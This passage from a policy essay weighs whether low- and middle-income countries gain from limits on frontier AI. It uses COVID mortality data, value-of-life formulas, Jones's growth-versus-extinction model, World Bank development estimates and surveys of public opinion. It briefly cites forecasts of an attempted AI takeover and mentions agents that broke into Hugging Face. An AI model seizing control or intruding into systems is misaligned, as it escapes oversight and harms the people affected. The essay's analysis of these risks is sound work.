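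In the table below, each income group's share of the deaths comes from WHO's *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022), and the other columns come from Wong and colleagues. The vaccination figures are for the median country in each group and include only people who had completed a first course.

| Income group | Share of excess deaths, 2020–21 | Excess deaths a year per 100,000 people aged 60 and over | Vaccinated by end of 2022, all ages | Vaccinated by end of 2022, older adults |
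|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 15% | 308 | 74% | 90% |
| Upper-middle | 28% | 423 | 50% | 70% |
| Lower-middle | 53% | 1,039 | 51% | 73% |
| Low | 4% | 752 | 21% | 33% |

Older people's excess death rate was 2.4 times as high in low-income countries as in high-income countries, and 3.4 times as high in lower-middle-income countries. Across all ages, though, low-income countries have nearly a tenth of the world's people but had 4% of the excess deaths, while high-income countries have about a sixth of the people and had 15%. The main reason is probably that low-income countries have younger populations. About one person in twenty there is over 60, compared with nearly one in four in high-income countries.

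India also strongly affects the totals, with an estimated 4.74 million excess deaths, almost a third of the world's total and about 60% of those in lower-middle-income countries. The other countries in that group had about a fifth of the world's excess deaths, roughly in line with their share of its population. Much of the apparent disadvantage of lower-middle-income countries therefore comes from India's wave in mid-2021, though the interval around India's figure is wide (3.31 to 6.45 million).

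The estimates for the poorest countries are weaker still. Only 6 of the 47 countries in WHO's African region had monthly records. For countries without records, the model used income level as one of its predictors, so its estimates are not independent evidence that income matters.

Other researchers have also found more deaths in middle-income countries than in rich ones. *Global Excess Mortality during COVID-19 Pandemic*, which pooled 20 studies of 79 countries, reports 76 excess deaths per 100,000 people in high-income countries, 150 in upper-middle-income countries and 133 in lower-middle-income countries. But the pattern has exceptions. *Global health 2050* reports that excess deaths up to May 2023 were 3.8% of normal deaths in Japan, 6.9% in Nigeria, 14% in the United States, 21% in both India and Ethiopia, and 26% in Russia. Bulgaria had the highest rate of excess deaths of any country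 in 2020 and 2021, according to *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates*. As a member of the European Union it had early access to vaccines, but most Bulgarians did not take them.

A better test of resilience is to compare people of the same age who caught the same virus. For *Assessing the burden of COVID-19 in developing countries*, Levin, Owusu-Boaitey and colleagues (2022) collected every representative antibody survey done in developing countries by February 2021. They used these to estimate how many people of each age had been infected, allowing for test errors and fading antibodies, and compared the result with deaths. An infected person in a developing country was about twice as likely to die as someone of the same age in a high-income country. Vaccines can't explain the difference, because they had hardly reached these countries by then.

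Medical care is a more likely explanation. Malawi had 25 critical-care beds for 19 million people, according to *A Framework for Improving Policy Priorities in Managing COVID-19 Challenges*. Older people in developing countries also caught the virus about as often as younger ones, which suggests that families and governments could do little to protect them. These disadvantages roughly cancelled the benefit of having young populations. About 0.5% of infected people died in the median developing country that Levin and colleagues studied, similar to the rate in high-income countries.

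Their younger populations alone should have given poorer countries a large advantage against COVID-19. *The SARS-CoV-2 pandemic* cites a review of 27 studies in which the virus killed about 0.01% of infected people aged 25, 1.4% of those aged 65 and 15% of those aged 85. Ghisolfi, Almås and colleagues (2020), in *Predicted COVID-19 fatality rates*, used age, sex and existing illness to predict a fatality rate of 0.11% in western sub-Saharan Africa and 1.07% in the richest parts of Asia and the Pacific. They warned that their predictions for poorer regions were minimums, because the calculations assumed hospitals like those in rich countries.

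### What might protect poorer countries

A young population protects a country only against diseases that mostly kill the old. The 1918 influenza killed unusually many young adults, and someone designing a pathogen would have no reason to spare them. Murray, Lopez and colleagues (2006), in *Estimation of potential global pandemic influenza mortality*, used death records from the 1918 pandemic to find how mortality varied with income, then applied the results to the population of 2004. They estimated that a similar virus would kill about 62 million people, 96% of them in developing countries. Medicine has improved since 1918, so the total may be too high, but poorer countries have benefited less from the improvement.

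Poorer countries may be safer from digital failures because they depend less on digital systems. About 27% of people in low-income countries used the internet in 2024, against 93% in high-income countries, according to the UN's International Telecommunication Union. That July, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It grounded flights and delayed hospital appointments in rich countries, but a farmer selling maize for cash in northern Mozambique would not have noticed the failure.

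This protection may not last long. Abungu and colleagues point out that internet use in Myanmar rose from under 1% of the population in 2011 to about 44% in 2020. A country that skips bank branches and goes straight to mobile payments may have no older system to fall back on. In Kenya, a cyberattack in July 2023 disrupted the government's online services portal, and some people could not pay by mobile phone. Repairs take longer where there are few engineers. A low-income country has less to lose from an attack on software today, but it might recover more slowly than a rich one.

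Growing food locally would help after a nuclear war or a collapse in trade. Families who eat what they grow don't need a working port to get food, though many of them need imported fertiliser and have little food stored. Poorer countries also differ greatly from one another. Egypt is the world's largest wheat importer, and a long interruption to shipping would hurt it more than it would hurt Uganda.

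Remoteness is the remaining advantage, and most of the countries that benefit from it are rich. In *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (2020), Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, public health researchers in New Zealand, ranked 20 island states by how well they might preserve a functioning society. All 20 have more than 250,000 people and no land borders, and they were scored on location, population, resources and society. The top three were all high-income countries. Australia came first, closely followed by New Zealand and then Iceland, with the others well behind.

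Their *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight-reducing catastrophes* (2022) assessed which islands could still feed themselves if smoke blocked the sun. The same three did best, along with the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu, both lower-middle-income countries. Boyd and Wilson warned that even New Zealand might break down without imported fuel and machine parts. The Solomon Islands and Vanuatu have less industry to make up for lost imports, but less of daily life there depends on industry.

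COVID-19 followed a similar pattern. *Global age-sex-specific mortality* lists seven places with fewer deaths than normal across 2020 and 2021: Taiwan, Japan, New Zealand, Iceland, Antigua and Barbuda, Barbados and Mongolia. Six of them are high-income islands. Mongolia, a lower-middle-income country at the time, has long land borders that few people cross. Most people in low- and middle-income countries don't live anywhere so isolated.

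### The lag in defences

Defences against new dangers tend to reach poorer countries last. Britain began vaccinating against COVID-19 on 8 December 2020. COVAX, the scheme for sharing vaccines between countries, made its first delivery to Ghana on 24 February 2021. The 600,000 doses were enough to protect about 1% of Ghanaians. Rich governments had bought much of the early supply in advance, and India, whose factories were meant to provide many of COVAX's doses, kept them for its own people when its second wave struck. At the end of 2021, fewer than one person in ten in low-income countries had received a dose. In *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) estimated that meeting COVAX's target of 20% coverage that year would have averted a further 45% of deaths in low-income countries.

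The harm from the delay is visible in countries that held the virus off at first. According to *Global health 2050*, deaths in the Philippines were 1.2% below normal in 2020 and 38% above normal in 2021. In Indonesia the excess rose from 1.7% to 31%. Japan and South Korea also avoided excess deaths in 2020, and in 2021 theirs rose only to about 2%. Most people in Japan and South Korea had been vaccinated by the end of that year, whereas the more dangerous Delta variant reached Indonesia and the Philippines before most people there had received any vaccine. The four countries differ in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that holding a danger off helps most when a defence arrives in the meantime.

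Frontier limits could in theory delay a dangerous AI capability in the same way. Suppose attackers everywhere gain the capability w months before a country's defences are ready. If limits delay the attackers by s months while defensive work continues, the country's exposure shortens by s or w months, whichever is smaller. If the gap is 6 months in a rich country and 30 in a poor one, a 3-month delay shortens exposure by 3 months in both. A 12-month delay shortens it by 6 months in the rich country, closing its gap, and by 12 in the poor one. Slowing the frontier therefore shortens exposure more in poorer countries than in rich ones only if the slowdown lasts longer than the rich countries' gap.

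The calculation also assumes that defences can advance while frontier AI does not. This is reasonable for stocks of masks, laboratories that test sewage for viruses, and hospital oxygen. It is less reasonable for software, where the best tool for finding and fixing flaws may be the model that the limits delay. A poor country also has to spend money during the extra months to benefit from them, and one that can't afford oxygen this year may not be able to afford it next year. The type of limit also matters. If a company held back a powerful model from the public but let selected American customers use it to repair their systems, the rich country's gap would shrink but the poor country's might not.

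Some people think the lag will be short because defences are cheap to copy. A software fix, for example, costs almost nothing to send to another computer. Some safeguards protect people everywhere, no matter which country they operate in, such as filters that stop a model from giving out instructions for a weapon, or screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Malawians benefit from these even if Malawi doesn't pay for them.

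COVID-19 gives only partial support to this view. AstraZeneca licensed its vaccine to an Indian manufacturer that could sell it for a few dollars a dose, so the design spread quickly. Wong and colleagues judge that global supply was large enough by late 2021, but a year later the median low-income country had vaccinated only 21% of its people. They blame both poor access to vaccines and a limited capacity to deliver them quickly. *Estimates of the Global Burden of COVID-19* adds that governments of low-income countries spent a much larger share of their health budgets on the pandemic than other governments did, but far less per person.

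HIV treatment took even longer to spread. Effective drug combinations became available in rich countries in 1996, and by 2001 an Indian company was offering a generic version for about a dollar a day. At the end of 2003, only about 100,000 of the millions of people in sub-Saharan Africa who needed the drugs were taking them. Funding from foreign governments later raised that number enormously, so the lag was partly a political choice.

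In both cases the drug was easier to copy than the clinics, staff and budgets needed to deliver it. Defences that require little local work, such as automatic software updates, should therefore spread fastest, and defences against pandemics will probably take longest. Even updates need somebody to install them, as the WannaCry attack showed.

### Exposure by pathway

Extinction would kill everyone, whatever their country's hospitals or location. An engineered pandemic would probably hit poorer countries harder, although the gap would depend on the disease. If patients could survive it with oxygen and good nursing, as many did with COVID-19, access to care would make a large difference. If it killed half of those infected whatever doctors did, Norway's few hundred critical-care beds would give it little advantage over Malawi, which has 25. Vaccines would matter in either case, and Norway would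 probably get them first. Poorer countries' young populations helped them in 2020 but might not in another pandemic.

Some digital failures would do less harm in poorer countries, at least for now. The advantage is greatest where most people still use cash and paper, and it shrinks as countries adopt the technology their governments want. A middle-income country with online tax collection and few security specialists may already have lost it.

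The harm from a lasting concentration of power is harder to compare between poorer and rich countries. Abungu and colleagues have a good argument that weak courts and underfunded civil society groups make it easier for a ruler to use AI for repression. But such a ruler could do a great deal with today's surveillance tools, so a cap on future models would protect citizens less than rules on what companies may sell to their government.

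## Do development gains outweigh the risk for a poorer country?

The second premise of the shared-exposure reply is that, for a late-developing country, the harm that frontier limits avoid outweighs their cost, or (p − q) × D > C in the earlier notation. To check this, a government must measure deaths and lost income in the same unit. Economists usually use the value of a statistical life, which is the total amount a population would pay for small cuts in risk that together prevent one expected death. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra one-in-10,000 risk of dying each year in return for $900 more a year. On average, one of them will die each year because of the extra risk, and together they receive $9 million a year for accepting it. The value of a statistical life is therefore $9 million, though this doesn't imply that anyone would accept certain death for that sum.

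### A worked example

Let m be the share of a country's people whom a catastrophe would kill, V the value of a statistical life in years of average consumption, and k the cost of the limits as a share of one year's national consumption. The limits are worth having when

(p − q) × m × V > k.

This test leaves out lost income, and it ignores people who have not yet been born, so it understates the harm.

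Suppose, for illustration, that limits cut the probability of a catastrophe by one percentage point, that the catastrophe would kill 10% of the country's people, and that a life is worth 160 years of one person's consumption. The limits are then worth 0.01 × 0.1 × 160 = 0.16, or 16% of one year's consumption. The country should accept them if they cost 1% of consumption a year for ten years, but not if they cost that much for twenty.

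The figure of 160 comes from *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe, 2019), which gives advice on valuing lives in low- and middle-income countries. Few researchers have measured the value directly in the poorest countries, so the paper recommends trying several figures. The highest, 160 times average income, is roughly the American ratio. (The paper uses income, which is usually somewhat larger than consumption.) Another starts from the American value and reduces it with an income elasticity of 1.5, so the value falls by about 1.5% for each 1% fall in income. It falls faster than income because people who spend most of their money on food and rent can spare a smaller share of it for safety.

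The result depends heavily on the elasticity. With an elasticity of 1, a life is worth the same number of years' consumption everywhere. With 1.5, that number falls in proportion to the square root of income. In a country 40 times poorer than the United States, roughly as poor as Malawi after adjusting for prices, it falls from 160 years to about 25, and the same limits are worth only 2.5% of a year's consumption.

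Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, found an elasticity close to 1 outside the United States, which supports the higher figure. There is also reason to think 25 is too low. Someone with 40 years left will consume 40 years' worth of goods, so a value of 25 suggests that they value being alive less than what they will consume. That figure is defensible only if they give much less weight to distant years.

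The table applies the formula to the country that is 40 times poorer. The middle row uses a value of about 90 years, which comes from one version of an economic model described below.

| Value of a life, in years' consumption | 10% die, probability cut by 1 point | 10% die, probability cut by 0.1 points | Everyone dies, probability cut by 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 16% | 1.6% | 160% |
| 90 | 9% | 0.9% | 90% |
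| 25 | 2.5% | 0.25% | 25% |

The largest entries are less reliable because economists estimate the value of a statistical life from small risks and small payments. A Malawian family could not give up more than a year's consumption without going hungry, whatever they thought of the danger. But even the lowest value in the last column would justify a substantial sacrifice if limits cut the probability of extinction by a full percentage point.

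Some people object to valuing a life in Malawi below one in Norway, and they are right to when a donor or a foreign government uses such figures to decide whom to save. Here, though, the formula compares what Malawians would gain in safety with what they would give up. Using the American value would imply that their government should spend money on AI safety that most of them might prefer to spend on food.

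### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The formula assumes the cost of limits is known. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones worked out how much extinction risk people should accept for faster growth. In the simpler of the paper's two models, a society chooses how many years to use a powerful AI. Each year of use makes people richer at a rate g and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. For simplicity, all the growth and all the risk occur at once, and the survivors keep their higher consumption for ever.

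One more year of use adds g to consumption but brings an expected loss of δ × v, where v is the value of one year of life, measured in years of consumption. The society should therefore continue until v has risen to g/δ. Jones put v at about 6 for an average American, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000.

As people get richer, v rises, because extra money adds less to their well-being, while death still ends all of it. How fast v rises depends on risk aversion, γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, so well-being can grow without limit. If γ is 2 or more, well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption grows.

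Jones assumed that AI would raise growth to 10% a year, against about 2% in the United States historically. He acknowledged making up his two values for the yearly risk of extinction, 1% and 2%. With a risk of 1%, g/δ is 10, so the society should use the AI until v rises from 6 to 10. If γ is 1, this takes 40 years, makes people 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it takes only 4.5 years, makes people 57% richer and carries a 4% chance of extinction. With a risk of 2%, g/δ is 5, below the starting v of 6, so the society should not use the AI at all.

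His other model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest probability of extinction worth accepting.

| Risk aversion (γ) | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
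| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth would justify only a small risk of extinction, but longer lives would justify a large one. A person who already has plenty gains little from having more, whereas an extra year of life does not lose value in the same way. Extinction also takes away years of life, so the gain and the loss can be compared directly. Jones calculated that if AI doubled everyone's lifespan and future years counted as much as present ones, a chance of extinction of up to 50% could be worth taking.

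That result depends on treating a 10% chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones acknowledged that many people consider extinction worse, which would lower all the figures. He also left out the option that frontier limits offer of waiting while researchers make AI safer, though he noted that delay might be best. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* later extended the model to include a pause. In August 2025 its author reported an error in the original code and said that the corrected version makes a pause the best choice in some cases.

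### The same gamble at low incomes

Jones pointed out that people in the poorest countries, like poor people in the United States, would be more willing to risk their lives for much higher living standards. His formula can be used to estimate how much more willing. If γ is 1, v is 6 for an average American but only about 2.3 for someone who consumes a fortieth as much, which makes 40 years of remaining life worth about 90 years of that person's consumption. At a yearly extinction risk of 2%, the formula implies that Americans should not use the AI at all. It implies that people in the poorer country should use it for 27 years, which would make them about 15 times richer and carry a 42% chance of extinction.

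The possibility that development gains outweigh the risk is the most serious challenge to the second premise. Someone who has lost a child to malaria for lack of money might reasonably accept dangers that a comfortable person in California would not. If AI offered poor countries 10% growth and nothing else did, their governments could fully understand the risk of extinction and still oppose limits on AI.

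However, the calculation depends on γ being 1. If γ is 2, the formula implies that anyone who consumes less than a seventh as much as an average American would be better off dead. That is absurd, since it would apply to billions of people, so the formula cannot be used for poor countries in this case. It therefore supports a bold choice by poor countries only if γ is 1, an assumption about risk that also leads rich countries to choose boldly.

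The size of the gain matters just as much. Jones assumed the same 10% growth for everyone, but poorer countries will probably gain less from AI than rich ones, at least at first. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* estimates that in the most optimistic scenario, AI would raise potential growth during the 2020s by 0.8 points a year in developing economies (from 4.1% to 4.9%) and by 2.4 points in advanced economies (from 1.2% to 3.6%).

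Dividing the extra growth by v gives the highest yearly risk worth taking. For advanced economies, 2.4 divided by 6 is 0.4%. For the country that is 40 times poorer, 0.8 divided by 2.3 is about 0.35%. On these figures, its people have no more reason than Americans to take the risk, because their smaller gain offsets their greater need for income. The comparison is rough, since developing economies as a group are much richer than Malawi, but it shows why poverty alone is not enough to establish that the gains outweigh the risk.

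Longer lives might make a stronger case. If average lifespan in a country were 65 years and AI raised it to 73, about the world average, the reasoning behind Jones's 50% figure would justify an 11% chance of extinction. But people in many countries already live to 73 without frontier AI, with vaccines, clean water, decades-old medicines and enough nurses. A country could get most of the gain by paying for these, without taking the risk.

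### Discounting and the date of the danger

A government might accept that AI is dangerous and still put growth first because the danger lies in the future. Economists often give future losses less weight using a rule that Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician, set out in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928). The discount rate is

r = ρ + ηg.

Here ρ is how much less people care about something merely because it comes later, g is now the growth of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. A fast-growing country should discount the future more heavily, because its people will be richer later and will miss a given sum less.

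Suppose ρ is 1% and η is 1.5. If consumption per person grows by 5% a year, r is 8.5%. If it grows by 1.5%, as in many rich countries, r is 3.25%. The table shows how much weight a loss retains at different dates.

| Years until the loss | Weight at 8.5% a year | Weight at 3.25% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78% | 91% |
| 20 | 18% | 52% |

The fast-growing country should give a catastrophe 20 years away about a third of the weight that the slow-growing one does, but the difference is small if the catastrophe is three years away. The case for growing first and dealing with AI risk later therefore depends heavily on when the catastrophe would happen.

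Forecasts about advanced AI vary widely. Amodei and some others expect AI that could replace a remote office worker by the end of the 2020s, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (2025). Christiano thinks an attempted AI takeover is possible as early as 2027. In 2024 Abungu and colleagues expected highly capable AI within five to ten years, or between 2029 and 2034. The researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047.

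These forecasts differ in what they predict, and none gives a date for a catastrophe. A loss of control might come years after the arrival of highly capable AI or never happen, while an engineered pandemic might require much less capable models. But a government can discount the danger without knowing its date. If it thinks the danger is equally likely to come in 3 years or in 21, the average weight is 47% at the higher discount rate and 71% at the lower one. At the higher rate, more than four-fifths of the total comes from the early date. A moderate chance of early danger is therefore enough that discounting alone does not settle whether development gains outweigh the risk.

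Short forecasts also imply earlier benefits. If AI could transform farming in three years, a delay would hurt the country sooner. Short forecasts remove only the difference in timing between immediate gains and distant harm.

Deaths also shouldn't be discounted like lost income, because a country puts a higher value on its people's lives as it gets richer. If that value rises with an elasticity of 1.5 over time, as some economists assume it does between countries, the rise exactly cancels the growth part of the discount rate in the example. Only ρ, at 1% a year, is left, so a death 20 years away keeps 82% of its weight in both countries. With an elasticity of 1, it would keep 50% in the fast-growing country. The 18% weight is therefore right for a lost factory but far too low for a lost life. Economists who use a high elasticity to argue that poor countries should spend less on safety today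 must also accept that those countries will value safety much more as they grow.

### What AI could add to development

The World Bank makes the most detailed case that developing countries have a lot to gain from AI. It argues from their shortages of skilled people. Sub-Saharan Africa had 2.9 doctors for every 10,000 people in 2019, against a world average of 16.7, and training more takes decades. AI could let nurses screen patients for diseases that only specialists can now detect, or give farmers advice that a handful of government experts cannot deliver in person. The Bank says AI could achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century.

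Some of the gains are impressive. In Ghana, an AI tutor called Rori taught mathematics by text message to pupils with basic phones. Pupils who used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months gained nearly an extra year of learning, at about $5 each. In the Indian state of Telangana, AI weather forecasts helped small farmers adjust their spending, and some saved up to $560. Kenya's courts used an algorithm to assign more than 10,000 cases a year to mediators.

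The risk to jobs also looks smaller in poorer countries than in rich ones. According to the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), generative AI could automate 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2% in high-income ones. It could make workers more productive in 16.2% of jobs in developing economies, close to the 18.7% in high-income countries.

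The evidence for large gains across a whole economy is much weaker. The World Bank reports that of 9,762 studies of AI in health care, only 17 measured how a tool for front-line health workers affected health, quality of care or efficiency in places with few resources. In Kenya, an AI adviser for small businesses improved results for firms that were already doing well but worsened them for struggling firms, whose owners tended to follow generic advice that did not suit them. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise American productivity by a total of only 0.66% over ten years. Other economists expect much more, and the growth scenarios cover the full range of these views. The Bank warns that its growth figures are very uncertain and assume that countries keep adopting AI at current rates.

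A government weighing frontier limits needs to know how much these gains would depend on the next generation of models. The World Bank's report suggests that they would depend on it relatively little, at least for now. Rori works by text message, and the Kenyan courts use a kind of predictive software much older than chatbots. The Bank thinks results in developing countries will depend less on how capable AI becomes than on how widely and well people use it. Differences in adoption account for about two-thirds of the expected productivity gap between advanced and developing economies. Nearly a quarter of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT in April 2025, compared with 0.7% in low-income countries. Almost a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa have no reliable electricity, which they would need before a better model could help them.

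Lechuga López and Lara (2026), in *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, reach a similar conclusion from a more pessimistic starting point. They argue that intelligence brings diminishing returns once electricity, institutions and political authority become the bottleneck. For example, an AI might design an excellent vaccination programme that a ministry can't carry out because it has no refrigerated trucks. They also fear that banks, insurers and governments will increasingly use AI to decide whom to serve, and that these systems will favour people with digital records. A street trader in Lima who deals in cash might lose access to credit even if no machine takes over her work. This is a hypothesis, but if it is right, more powerful AI could make some poor people worse off even as average income rises.

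### AI and export-led growth

Frontier AI might also close off the route some poor countries took to become rich. AI Frontiers describes a development ladder that starts with simple manufactured exports such as clothing. South Korea's income per person rose from $67 in 1953 to about $33,000 in 2020. Its companies began with textiles, moved into heavy industry and later made electronics. They could sell abroad because their wages were far lower than those in rich countries. Workers took the skills they learned to other firms, and the profits from one industry helped pay for the next.

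AI could weaken this process at several points. Many countries now hope to skip factories and sell services. Kenya, for example, wants to create a million outsourcing jobs in five years. But chatbots can do much of the work of call centres and data-entry offices. In manufacturing, smarter machines reduce the advantage of cheap labour and raise the cost of starting a competitive factory. Some experts cited by AI Frontiers predict that Bangladesh could lose up to 60% of its garment jobs within 15 years. When fewer people are employed, fewer learn skills they could take elsewhere.

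If this is right, the ladder-pulling objection is partly backwards. The leading companies would remove the ladder by continuing, and a limit on frontier AI would leave it in place for longer. For a country such as Bangladesh, C might even be negative, because slower automation would protect its exports. Such a country could support frontier limits for economic reasons even if it didn't believe that an AI catastrophe was likely.

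The evidence so far is mixed. The World Bank cites a freelance platform on which jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025. In South Asia, employers posted about 20% fewer vacancies each month for the white-collar jobs that AI can most easily replace. But other studies found that AI increased outsourcing or had no measurable effect. Across low- and middle-income countries, the fall in vacancies after ChatGPT's release was small, and researchers could not rule out chance. AI Frontiers concedes that it is too early for concrete evidence about manufacturing.

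Some developing countries are also benefiting from the AI boom. They supply about half of the world's exports of goods used to build AI systems, led by China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand. A pause in building large data centres would cost Malaysian electronics workers income, but might protect call-centre workers in Manila.

A frontier limit would only partly protect exports. Today's models can already handle many customer calls, and a cap on future training runs would not remove them from the market. The limit would offer more protection against AI that could do a remote worker's whole job, or robots that could sew a shirt cheaply, because companies have not yet perfected either. Even then, it would only delay the loss of cheap labour as an advantage. Kenya would need to use that time to train people for work that AI complements, such as nursing or repairing solar panels.

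Exposed services also contribute more to growth than to employment. In Kenya, information technology, professional services and finance provided 2% of jobs but 19% of growth between 2006 and 2019. A country could therefore lose much of its growth with little change in employment. Malawi has far fewer such jobs, so it has less to lose from automation and less to gain from slowing it.

### The cost of delay

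For a country that only uses AI, a limit at the frontier usually delays access to better models rather than preventing it. If AI would eventually raise consumption by a share L, and the limit delays the whole process by d years, a simple estimate of the total loss is L × d years' consumption, before discounting.

Suppose, again for illustration, that AI adds 0.8 percentage points a year to growth for ten years, leaving consumption about 8% higher. A one-year delay then costs about 8% of a year's consumption in total. In the first worked example, limits that cut the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point were worth 16% of a year's consumption, so the country should accept the delay. With the lower value of life, the same limits were worth 2.5%, so it should refuse.

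But the country could keep using existing models under a frontier limit, and most of its gains might come from those. If only a quarter of the 8% depended on new models, the delay would cost 2%, and the limits would pass the test at both life values, though only just at the lower one. If the limits cut the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points instead of 1, they would fail at both. The share of gains that depends on new models and the effect of limits on risk are therefore both important unknowns.

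Making the same comparison in lives avoids putting a price on them. In a country of ten million people, limits that cut the probability of a catastrophe killing 10% of the population by one percentage point would save 10,000 lives on average. A poor country of that size might lose roughly 20,000 children under five each year. If the limits delayed new models by a year, they would lead to more deaths overall only if those models would have prevented more than about half of these child deaths. If the limits cut the probability by only 0.1 points, the threshold would fall to about one child death in twenty, which is much easier to imagine. Anyone who thinks AI catastrophe is very unlikely could fairly object to limits on these grounds alone.

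Poorer countries already wait for the best models, mostly because of price. The World Bank reports that the cost of processing a million tokens (small pieces of text) with a model as good as the first ChatGPT fell from about $20 in late 2022 to $0.07 two years later. A rural clinic that could not afford the service in 2022 could afford it in 2024. Prices could keep falling under a cap on training, because engineers would still find cheaper ways to run existing models. A pause might let poor countries narrow the gap with rich ones if they used the time to extend electricity and collect data in local languages.

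Open-weight models also shorten the wait. In *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about a year. ChinaTalk's more recent estimate for Chinese developers, who release many of their models openly, was six to seven months. A company in Lagos can download such a model, adapt it to Yoruba and run it without a foreign supplier's permission. If the leaders paused for a year, open models would probably reach the new frontier about a year later than otherwise, but the company would still have the model it was using.

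It would be different if the limits restricted open models, which governments worried about bioweapons have reason to do. Commenting on the World Bank's report, the Global Times called cheap Chinese-built models the most practical way for developing economies to enter the AI era. Chinese state media have an interest in promoting Chinese products, but the argument is a strong one for a ministry that cannot afford American subscriptions or does not trust them. The World Bank says that the share of notable new models that are open has fallen since 2020, even without a ban.

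If releasing the weights of powerful models were banned, the ministry could still pay a company for access. But the company could raise its prices or withdraw the service, and the ministry could no longer adapt the strongest models to its own needs. If the ban had no end date, d would have no fixed value, and the loss would grow by L every year. A government in that position could reasonably ask for guaranteed access or other compensation before agreeing to the ban.

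## Do people in developing countries want limits on frontier AI?

Even if frontier limits would benefit a country, its people might not want them. In surveys, people in developing countries are mostly more hopeful about AI and more trusting of it than people in rich countries. But pollsters have seldom asked them about frontier limits, and someone can like the chatbot on her phone and still want governments to restrict the most powerful models.

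### Hope and worry in rich and poor countries

In June 2026, the British research firm Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, eight of them rich. According to GZERO Media (2026), Nigeria had the highest net share of people who thought AI would make society better, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. The United States and Canada had the highest net share who thought it would make society worse.

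Gallup found that more adults felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of the 37 countries it polled (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). In 25 of them, most adults who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives.

The largest study of trust in AI, by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries. In emerging economies 57% of people said they trusted AI, against 39% in advanced economies. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* adds that people in emerging economies also use AI more and more often think its benefits outweigh its risks. These differences remain after adjusting for age and education, and are most consistent in China, India, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia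 and the United Arab Emirates. However, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates are rich and China builds frontier AI, so only India, Nigeria and Egypt are clearly countries that the shared-exposure reply has to persuade.

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found more ambivalence. Pew asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In no country were more than three in ten mainly excited. Futurism lists Brazil with the United States, Italy and Australia as the places where concern was most common, yet Brazilians were among the most optimistic people in Public First's survey. Both results could be right, since someone can expect AI to improve society and still feel uneasy about encountering it every day. Such a large difference between questions is a reason not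 to rely on any single poll.

Attitudes also vary between regions and over time. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that people in Asia and Latin America are more positive about AI, while those in Europe and North America are more nervous. Worldwide, nearly as many people say AI excites them as say it makes them nervous, and many say both. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which compiles several large surveys, reports that Southeast Asians are among the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it. In India, though, the share of people nervous about AI rose by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025.

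### Who answers the polls

Most of these surveys are online, so they leave out many of the people who matter most here. Ipsos warns that its respondents in countries such as India, Indonesia and South Africa are more urban, better educated or better off than the general population. In low-income countries, where most people are offline, an online panel can't represent the public. Adjusting for education does not solve this, because a farmer who joins an online panel probably differs from her neighbours in other ways too.

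Pew Research Center interviewed people face to face in Kenya, Nigeria, India, Indonesia and several other countries, so its samples are much better. It found that only 14% of adults in India and 12% in Kenya had heard a lot about AI, compared with about half in Japan, Germany, France and the United States.

Lack of exposure may explain some of villagers' trust in AI in poorer countries, and the rise in nervousness in India fits that explanation. But in Pew's survey, educated people and those who were online almost constantly were more likely to be excited about AI, and in the Melbourne survey, respondents in emerging economies used AI more than those in rich countries. Lack of exposure does not explain why office workers in Lagos trust AI more than office workers in Berlin.

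Everyday use of AI teaches people little about catastrophe. Someone who writes letters with a chatbot may never have heard that a swarm of agents broke into Hugging Face. Gallup tested whether people who have heard of AI but don't use it can answer questions about it, and found the results encouraging. One non-user in India explained that AI tools improve as they receive more training data. Gallup is now asking such questions in its 2026 World Poll, which covers more than 140 countries. It wants to see how well non-users understand them before drawing firm conclusions.

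### Polls about a pause

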